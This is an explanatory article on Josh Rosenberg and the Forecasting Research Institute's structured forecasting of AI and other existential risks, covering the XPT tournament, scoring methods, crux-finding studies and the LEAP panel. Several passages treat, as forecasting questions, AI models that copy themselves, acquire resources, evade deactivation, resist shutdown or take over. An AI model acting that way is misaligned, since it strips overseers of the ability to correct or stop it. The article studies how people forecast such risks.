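# Josh Rosenberg's case for structured forecasting in AI policy

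## Rosenberg, the Forecasting Research Institute and the 2022 tournament

Josh Rosenberg is chief executive and co-founder of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict events and how better predictions could help decision-makers. He argues that policymakers working on AI should collect numerical forecasts, on questions that events will later settle, from both subject experts and generalists with a record of forecasting well. Economists, AI company leaders and AI safety researchers expect very different things from the next few years, and nobody yet knows which of them to believe. If each group records its expectations now, a government can check them later and give more weight to whoever turned out to be right.

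Rosenberg worked at GiveWell, which evaluates charities, before joining the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose experiments founded the modern study of forecasting skill. Rosenberg says a major reason for the move was that many people make "very intense claims about the effect that AI will have on the world soon", and somebody ought to bring rigour to them. Rosenberg first appears in this work in the acknowledgments of *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a paper on forecasting threats to humanity, which thanks Rosenberg for "extensive support". Tetlock, Rosenberg, the economist Ezra Karger and three others then formed the core team of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). In its founding announcement, FRI described earlier forecasting research, including Tetlock's, as a proof of concept that had yet to become a practical tool. It also listed problems it did not know how to solve,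 including how to forecast improbable events and outcomes decades away.

Karger, rather than Rosenberg, gives the fullest case for asking forecasters for numbers. In a podcast interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he said that policy debates already rest on unstated forecasts. People at congressional hearings on AI assume that the risks are above zero and big enough to matter, but they rarely give a figure. Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, added that a person who calls AI risk "high" might mean 2% or 40%. Karger's model is the inflation surveys that economists have regularly conducted with professional forecasters since the 1960s, which let a central banker see what others expect and say where they go wrong.

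Karger made no stronger claim for the numbers, and said that experts and accurate forecasters "might both be wrong". The argument establishes that a debate without numbers still involves forecasts, but not whether the stated forecasts are good enough to act on. Judging that requires some way to score their accuracy.

### Keeping score

Tetlock's best evidence came from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran on geopolitical questions such as leadership turnover in Russia and Zimbabwe. The scoring rewarded probabilities close to 1 for events that happened and close to 0 for events that did not, and it penalised confident mistakes heavily. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the team's best method of pooling forecasts was on the right side of 50/50 for 86.2% of daily forecasts and did 60% better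 than the simple average of a control group whose members worked alone and without training.

FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* uses "superforecasters" for experienced forecasters with a record of accuracy on shorter-run questions in the Good Judgment Project's tournaments. They stood out on questions about the next year or two, such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost, but nobody has tested them on questions about 2100.

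The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the probability a person gave and what happened:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of questions, p is the forecast, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). This is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

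This scoring method is hard to apply to human extinction by 2100. Forecasters would wait most of a lifetime for their scores, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to calculate them. Prizes make the problem worse because an organiser can pay out only if humanity survives, so a forecaster who cares about the prize should say zero. Small probabilities also produce scores that are hard to tell apart. If one person says 3%, another says 0.38% and humanity survives, they score 0.0009 and 0.000014. Their forecasts differ eightfold, but their scores differ by less than a thousandth of a point, and nobody could tell from one result which of them had judged better.

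Karger and Tetlock had a substitute for scoring forecasts against real outcomes. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked forecasters to predict what other forecasters would say and rewarded them for accuracy. The idea is that if the others are careful and have the same incentive, the best guess at their answer is one's own best guess at the truth. On questions that did resolve, people randomly assigned to this method were as accurate as people scored against real outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. That is decent evidence that the method works for ordinary questions. It has an obvious weakness for questions about the far future, because it rewards forecasters for predicting a mistake that the group shares.

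### An early admission about nuclear war

Rosenberg ran into the limits of structured forecasting before FRI existed. In March 2022, two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the forecasting team Samotsvety (2022) estimated the chance that a Londoner would die in a nuclear strike within the next month, and advised against leaving the city. J. Peter Scoblic's *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast* (2022), which Rosenberg had edited, criticized the forecast on the same forum on March 26. Scoblic studies nuclear weapons at the think tank New America and had worked in the US Senate on approving the New START arms treaty. Rosenberg presented the piece as an "adversarial collaboration", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for work that opponents do together to find out where they differ.

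Both sides multiplied a chain of probabilities. Samotsvety started from a 0.067% chance that NATO and Russia would exchange nuclear fire within the month. Given that, it put the chance of a strike on London at 18%, the chance that an informed resident would fail to get out beforehand at 25%, and the share of people whom the strike would kill at 78%:

0.067% × 18% × 25% × 78% ≈ 0.0024%

Scoblic thought that a conventional war would almost certainly come first, and added it as a step. Scoblic gave such a war a 5% chance within the year and a 25% chance of turning nuclear. That makes 1.25% a year, or about 0.104% a month:

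0.104% × 65% × 70% × 78% ≈ 0.037%

The second figure is about fifteen times the first, and most of the difference comes from the middle steps. Scoblic's 65% for a strike on London reflects a belief that leaders would struggle to stop a nuclear war once it had begun. Strategists have argued about this since the start of the Cold War, with almost no data.

In the comments, Samotsvety's members objected that the probability of nuclear war can be calculated. They said a forecaster could start from Laplace's law of succession, which gives an event never seen in n trials a probability of 1/(n + 2), or could list the possible outcomes and start with equal odds on each. They listed four outcomes: a one-off accident, containment in Ukraine, containment in Europe, and escalation to places like London. A forecaster who knew nothing more would then put the chance of escalation to places like London at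 25%, not 50%.

The answer to this came from "Peter in collaboration with Josh". Scoblic wrote it in the first person and gave his own probabilities, and Rosenberg collaborated on the text. They conceded a good deal about forecasting. They wrote that the history of nuclear war is so short that it "does not enable us to validate any particular model of the risk". They did not object to trying such models, but they wanted to see them perform on similar real events first, and asked whether anyone had done this for rare events.

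They also pointed out that the starting odds depend on how one divides up the possibilities. One could count containment on one battlefield, in one region, in all of Ukraine and in Ukraine plus its neighbours as separate outcomes. Together with the accident, containment in Europe and escalation, that makes seven, so London's share drops from one in four to one in seven without any new information about the war.

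They broke the problem into steps, which helped only partly. NATO and Russia have a long record of confronting each other while mostly avoiding direct combat, so at least the first step could be estimated from some history. But Scoblic's 5% was the midpoint of a range from zero to ten percent, and the 25% combined Scoblic's own judgment with an informal survey of experts whose answers varied widely.

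Still, both sides could see from the steps where they disagreed. Scoblic accepted that Samotsvety had a better way of averaging earlier estimates of the baseline risk, and that residents who had decided in advance what would make them leave would be more likely to escape. Samotsvety estimated that the escape question alone accounted for a factor of three in the difference, and that adjusting for it brought Scoblic's forecast within the range of its own members' forecasts.

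### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Scoblic's critique opened with a note from Rosenberg announcing a larger forthcoming experiment in the same spirit. Karger and Tetlock had applied for funding for it in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published a widely cited table of his personal estimates of the risks to humanity, and Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey to compare it with. They and their colleagues spent about six months on definitions alone. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), extinction included a fall in world population to below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

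The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 80 of them experts and 89 superforecasters, though FRI's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reverses those two figures. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other risks. Everyone estimated the main dangers for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions.

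As Karger described it to Rodriguez and Harris, participants first forecast alone. They then revised their answers in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers merged those teams so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other, and in the last each team saw the other teams' conclusions. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in all. The organisers offered between $2,000 and $10,000 for taking part, depending on engagement and accuracy. They used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about dates after 2030 and paid bonuses for explanations that persuaded others.

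The table gives the median forecasts for 2100 that Karger reported in that interview. In rows about a specific danger, the experts are specialists in that danger.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2% |
| Nuclear war causes human extinction | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids and other natural causes end humanity | 0.004% | almost the same |
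| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

Karger pointed to the asteroid forecasts. If experts were just worse at handling tiny probabilities, they should have overestimated that risk too, and they didn't. The two groups agreed on risks with a long physical record and disagreed on those without one, which is roughly what the exchange about nuclear risk would suggest.

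The two groups disagreed less about AI itself than the risk figures suggest. Both expected advanced AI this century, by a definition that listed many capabilities, with experts forecasting 2046 and superforecasters 2060. They differed more over economic growth. The AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Both groups put AI first when the organisers asked where an extra $10,000 for reducing such risks should go, even though the superforecasters' estimate of the risk from AI was only 0.38%.

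Persuasion was the point of the tournament, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side's arguments materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion with money at stake. They thought this fit better with people looking for confirmation, and doing so more freely when no outcome will ever show them to be wrong, than with people weighing evidence and updating on it. In support, they noted that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

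That may be right, but the tournament's set-up suggests a more mundane explanation too. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) recalled slow comment threads, hasty notes from teammates and replies that arrived after they had forgotten the question. One had wanted to arrange calls but never could. Scoblic and Samotsvety had argued over five or six numbers, whereas the XPT spread its debaters across dozens of questions.

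Selection may also have skewed the expert medians. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. By one commenter's count, 51% of the experts who started dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The 3% figure reflects the views of the specialists who volunteered and stayed, and AI researchers at large might well give a different one.

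The wording of a question can also greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. In a companion survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when FRI showed people odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages. An FRI employee replied in the same thread that experts and superforecasters would probably be less easily swayed. That seems likely, but the tournament did not test it. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. It seems safer to rely on the gap between the groups than on either group's number.

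Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well participants predict other people's answers, did not settle which group to trust. Participants who did best on it gave lower estimates of every risk, and superforecasters did better than experts. But their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small circle of people who have talked to one another for years. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts' answers. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) later scored 38 of the near-term questions and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. A policymaker who read the XPT in 2023 had two estimates of the risk of AI-caused extinction, one eight times the other, and no track record to help choose between them. FRI's next study examined why the two groups disagreed.

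## 2023 to 2024: the search for early-warning indicators

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to use it, but people who disagree about 2100 may also disagree about nearer events. Suppose a worried expert thinks AI systems will probably learn to copy themselves and resist shutdown within a few years, and a sceptical superforecaster thinks they won't. By 2030 one of them will look wrong, and might then revise their forecast about 2100 too. FRI calls such a question a crux. It has a date and written criteria, and its answer would change somebody's view of a larger question. A crux that resolves years before the outcome people fear can serve as an early-warning indicator.

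Rosenberg led FRI's attempt to find such questions by getting the two camps to argue. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration they ran with 22 people in April and May 2023.

### Eight weeks of argument

The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, all of whom had put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, had recommended or approved the experts among them.

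The format addressed several complaints about the XPT. Participants discussed one subject instead of dozens. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other camp, in which both had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

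The larger question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. The two groups converged only slightly. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed the change to growing government and public attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, rather than to the debate.

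Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The first was that the camps had never understood each other. In a closing survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists mostly matched the other side's own. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against misunderstanding in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because some participants still complained that the other side had misread them. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study also noticed that the sceptics' list omitted the concerned group's own first argument, that humanity survives only if many things go right.

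### Measuring a crux

The other obvious explanation was that the camps expected different things to happen by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour. Participants gave the probability of a yes, then a conditional forecast of the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The probability of catastrophe if the answer was no follows by arithmetic.

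To rank the questions, FRI used two measures. Value of information (VOI) is the amount by which one person should expect an answer to move their forecast. With U for the catastrophe and C for a yes on the crux:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U given C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U given not C), P(U))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two forecasts are:

KL(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

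The logarithms are base 10. If a person's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, and p is right, KL is the average improvement in their score from switching from q to p. Someone who is nearly certain about U has little left to learn, so FRI also divides each VOI by its maximum, the VOI of a question that would settle U.

Value of discrimination (VOD) is the amount by which two people should expect an answer to narrow the gap between them. If their forecasts of U are a and b, their disagreement is D = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), and

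VOD = D now − [c × D after a yes + (1 − c) × D after a no]

Here c is a compromise between their two probabilities for the crux, which FRI calculates from the geometric mean of their odds. A negative VOD means they should expect to end up further apart.

An invented example shows how this works.

| Invented example | Chance of a yes | Risk now | Risk after a yes | Risk after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
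| Concerned person | 40% | 20% | 29% | 14% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 0.12% | 1% | 0.07% |
| Gap in percentage points | | 19.9 | 28.0 | 13.9 |

The concerned person's VOI is 0.0072, which is 3.3% of their maximum. The sceptic's is 0.0003, but that is 7.8% of a much smaller maximum.

If the question resolves yes, both people become more worried, and the gap between them widens because the concerned person's estimate rises by more percentage points. The gap narrows if the answer is no. The gap they should expect depends on how likely they think a yes is. It is 19.6 points using the concerned person's 40%, hardly less than today, 14.6 points using the sceptic's 5%, and 16.1 points using FRI's compromise of 15.8%.

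Nobody can coherently expect to change their own mind in a particular direction. The concerned person's possible updated forecasts, 29% and 14%, average to the original 20% when weighted by that person's own odds. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the sceptic's belief that the outcome will surprise the concerned person.

On FRI's logarithmic scale, the sceptic's eightfold jump counts for more, so even a yes narrows the disagreement slightly, from 0.461 to 0.450. The VOD is 0.115, a quarter of the original disagreement. No real question came close to this for the median pair.

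### What would change their minds

METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The strongest crux was whether it or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe tenfold, to 1%.

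Rosenberg and colleagues paired every sceptic with every concerned participant and examined the median pair. The sceptic's forecast was 0.20% and the concerned participant's was 22.9%. Their gap of 22.7 points would widen to about 30 if the question resolved yes and narrow to about 19 if it resolved no. On balance, they should expect the gap to narrow by about one point, or 5%, mostly because the concerned participant would become less worried if the years passed without such a finding.

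Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in both camps would not change their view of the risk of catastrophe based on whether US growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or whether Washington required companies to test AI models before deployment. Participants disagreed about what it would mean if world output grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 would become more worried and eight less. Some took such growth as a sign that people had AI under control, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. A government that watches growth figures for signs of danger would have the same trouble interpreting them.

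For each camp, the most informative question before 2030 was whether its own people would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether the median XPT superforecaster would put the risk at 5% or more. The concerned group's was whether three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would say that their estimates had halved. Most sceptics would ignore those researchers, so the median pair should expect the question about them to widen their disagreement by about 10%. Both questions also make poor early-warning indicators because they don't specify what evidence would have changed those people's minds.

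No single question had much effect, in part for a mathematical reason. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% cannot coherently give more than a 10% chance that it will later exceed 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues also concede that they may have missed better questions and that they never asked how people would react to several surprises at once.

The conditional forecasts are shaky. One question concerned two AI-caused disasters, the second worse than the first. The concerned participants' median forecast of catastrophe after such disasters was 37% when they had ten minutes to answer and 17% when they had an hour, which was lower than their forecast with no news. They also said that new AI policies would hardly change their forecasts, yet several changed them within weeks because policymakers had started taking notice. Most participants also treated a condition as evidence about the world rather than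 as a cause. A forecaster might be more worried after Congress passes an AI law, because something alarming probably led to it, and still think the law helps. So a government can't tell from these answers whether a policy would reduce the risk.

### Two views of the long run

If the camps mostly agree about what they could learn by 2030, their disagreement must be about later developments or more basic assumptions. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics thought that robots would lag behind, that companies would adopt AI slowly and that some important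 tasks would still need people.

The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a 1,000-year horizon. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance, and the median sceptic 30%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or push typical well-being below 4 out of 10. But the concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the centuries. For this century, the sceptics' median forecasts were far higher for widespread misery than for extinction, and the reverse was true of the concerned group. The survey is good evidence that the sceptics take AI seriously, but policymakers can't test the groups' agreement about the next 1,000 years before 2030.

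Rosenberg and colleagues' last explanation is that the two groups had different worldviews. The sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics thought many things had to go wrong for humanity to die out, whereas the concerned group thought humanity would survive only if many things went right. Rosenberg and colleagues also found the concerned group more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

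Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's post argued about that last finding. One objected that this way of reasoning counts as a worldview only if the concerned group also applies it to other subjects, and that applying it only to AI could be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record.

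A superforecaster who had worked on the XPT accepted that explanation but thought it didn't help the concerned side. The superforecaster argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one had failed to persuade careful people who had spent many hours on it. Others answered that the sceptics had earned their records on geopolitical questions lasting months, and that several concerned participants had records as good or better. They added that FRI had picked these sceptics because they disagreed. The superforecaster replied that nobody had picked the sceptics in the XPT for their scepticism, and they hadn't changed their minds either.

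That is a fair reason to trust the concerned group's forecasts less, but it gives little reason to trust the sceptics' forecasts more. The sceptics also failed to persuade careful people. A forecast of 0.1% that comes from multiplying the probabilities of many unlikely steps is a multi-step argument too, and it depends on having the right steps.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Many sceptics argued that killing everyone is extremely hard, so the definition of catastrophe might have created much of the gap between the groups. To check, Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a lower threshold, AI causing the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecast was 32% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics. The sceptics' figure is about eight times their forecast of existential catastrophe, so the definition does affect their answers. But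 the concerned group's figure is still about thirty times the sceptics', and the gap in percentage points is wider than it was for existential catastrophe.

An AI takeover was harder to define. Humans could lose control of the future without dying out, and one concerned participant cut a forecast of catastrophe from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to that possibility. Some participants didn't think it would necessarily be bad for AI to displace humans as the main force in the world. Rosenberg and colleagues admit their definition of takeover may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad. Two people who expect much the same loss of human control can therefore give very different probabilities of existential catastrophe.

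The gap between probability estimates may matter less for policy than it seems. One sceptic thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

### Asking experts for better questions

FRI's other approach was to get the questions from experts. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each, with Rosenberg conducting ten of the interviews. The interviewees named events that had a reasonable chance of happening and would substantially change their estimate of extinction risk, then said how large the change would be. A conditional tree shows such events as branches, each ending in a new probability of extinction.

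The team wrote 75 questions from the interviews. Eight sceptical superforecasters from the adversarial collaboration spent about a minute rating each one. The team then asked for about 20 minutes' thought on each question in a smaller set. For comparison, the same people rated popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

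This is decent evidence that asking for informative questions produces more of them, at least in the judgment of these eight people. Questions from forecasting sites are easy to beat, though, since people there mostly pick questions that interest them for their own sake. The study cannot show which indicators are best. The top question for 2030 was whether AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. Its average score was 3.55% of the maximum, but it would be about 0.5% without one forecaster's score of 25%. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no significant difference between any two questions.

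They also asked eleven concerned experts to rate some of the questions. The experts put the same question first for 2030, but they found questions about 2050 to 2070 far more informative, averaging 5.9% of the maximum compared with 0.63% for 2030. The best indicators for the people most worried about AI may therefore come too late to give much warning.

Combinations of events looked more promising. Seven of the superforecasters considered four indicators together. Their average estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting level if all four turned out badly, and fall to 0.3 times that level if none did. Several weak indicators might therefore be useful together, though combinations are even harder to forecast than single events.

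### From 2030 to 2100

Most of the collaboration's cruxes resolve by 2030, when it will be clearer which camp understood the near future better. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should affect trust in the same people's forecasts for 2100. The longest-range evidence they cite comes from Tetlock and others, who found that experts still beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of question, but were much less accurate than over short periods.

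A policymaker who trusts both people in the invented pair equally would put the risk at about 10%. The concerned person thought a yes eight times as likely as the sceptic did. If accuracy about the indicator carries over fully to 2100, a yes should lead the policymaker to trust the concerned person eight times as much as the sceptic, which raises the estimate to about 26%. If it doesn't carry over at all, the policymaker still weights their revised forecasts equally, and the estimate is 15%. After a no, the estimate is about 5.5% with full carry-over and 7% with none.

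## 2025 to 2026: the first forecasts are scored and policies are forecast

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) published its first evidence on how far accuracy about near events carries over to forecasts for 2100, which is partly an empirical question. By then, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved, on AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

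Both groups underestimated AI progress, though, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to what happened. MATH has competition problems, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long texts.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
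| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. Together, the four results are probably little stronger as evidence than a single result, because anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve got all four wrong for the same reason. If the results were independent, the ratios would multiply to favour the experts by a factor of about 65.

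The experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters in climate technology, but there the superforecasters were closer to the actual results. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the experts had forecast 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000. So the experts' better forecasts on AI may reflect insight into AI, or just a general tendency to expect fast technological progress.

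### What the scores say about 2100

FRI found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of the long-term risks. The people most worried about 2100 were about as accurate about 2024 as the least worried, so these results give policymakers no reason to shift towards either group's view.

The test was weak, however. Individual experts and superforecasters easily beat a sample of the educated public but failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. People who expect little to happen score well on such questions, so the questions are a poor way to settle whether AI will break with history. A correlation based only on the AI questions would be more relevant, but it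 would rest on a handful of related results.

FRI found that the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, although even the median did not beat the trend line. A government could use this finding at once, since asking many people and taking the median is safer than looking for one reliable forecaster.

The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

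### A forecast made for policy

In FRI's study of AI and biological risk, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked questions much closer to a decision that a government might face. Rosenberg is the third of thirteen authors on the paper, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, along with Karger and Tetlock. The researchers asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the probability that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change if AI acquired certain capabilities, and if governments and companies adopted certain safeguards.

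| Assumption | Median expert's risk for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a dangerous laboratory task | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, AI companies would keep their leading models' inner workings private and stop users from using prompts to get around the models' restrictions, and the law would require sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Generalists and experts gave similar answers.

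An official can use these figures to compare the safeguards' benefit with the cost of screening orders. If AI has the laboratory capability, the safeguards lower the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people by 0.85 percentage points, which saves at least 850 lives a year on average.

The study also avoided one problem with the conditional forecasts of 2023. Participants assumed the same AI capability with and without the safeguards, so they had less reason to treat a new law as a sign that AI had become more dangerous. But the answers are still judgments about something that has never happened. If the safeguards are adopted and no epidemic follows, that will barely help distinguish a yearly risk of 0.4% from one of 1.25%.

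Most participants thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

By the median expert's figures, this should have raised the risk from 0.3% to about 1.5%. A later FRI survey suggests that it didn't. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. The respondents' median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys used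 different samples, and some respondents may not have heard about o3. Still, people who imagine a capability seem to find it more alarming than people who already live with it. That is a serious problem for a government that wants to decide in advance how to respond when AI crosses a threshold.

Parry and colleagues, whose post does not list Rosenberg as an author, focused mainly on an experiment by the nonprofit Active Site. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt laboratory tasks over eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three main tasks. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group did.

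This time the forecasters had overestimated AI. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%, and the virologists were furthest off, with 30% and 40%. But Parry and colleagues warn that the samples were small, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. The experiment could also easily have missed a modest benefit from AI, because its percentages work out at five successful people in one group and four in the other.

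Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their forecasts also moved closer together, which had not happened in the XPT despite months of argument. They had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results, so the results may not be the only reason for these changes.

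### A standing panel

A single survey goes out of date quickly when AI moves this fast, so FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in November 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), on which Rosenberg is the second author, describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. The panel began with 339 experts. FRI also puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

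Many of LEAP's questions concern measurable outcomes in the next few years, so FRI can score the forecasts as the dates pass. Others depend on the panel's own later opinion. For example, AGI will count as having arrived when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists. This gives a vague term a definite test, but it also means that panellists are forecasting what their colleagues will say.

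The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) itself got this wrong at first. It reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the survey had asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" as the best description of events at the end of 2030. Someone certain that 23% of them would choose it and someone who saw a 23% chance that all of them would could both answer 23%. The same mistake appeared in *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's post announcing the panel, and FRI corrected both texts after readers objected.

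The panel has since raised its forecasts of how much AI will change society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from April and May 2026 with those from the previous summer. The answers are on a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

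The superforecasters now expect AGI slightly earlier than the experts do. Both groups gave an 80% chance that the panel would recognise AGI before 2100. If it does, the median superforecaster expected this in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. In the 2022 XPT, which used a different definition, the superforecasters had expected advanced AI 14 years later than the experts. Part of this reversal may come from LEAP's choice of experts, who include many economists and policy specialists.

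Even the new forecasts were too cautious about the next few months. METR measures AI by the length of the software tasks it can complete, timed by how long they take a skilled human. When the survey opened on April 20, the best model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% reliability, and the median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so more than four-fifths of the expected rise had happened within 18 days.

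### Slow and rapid worlds

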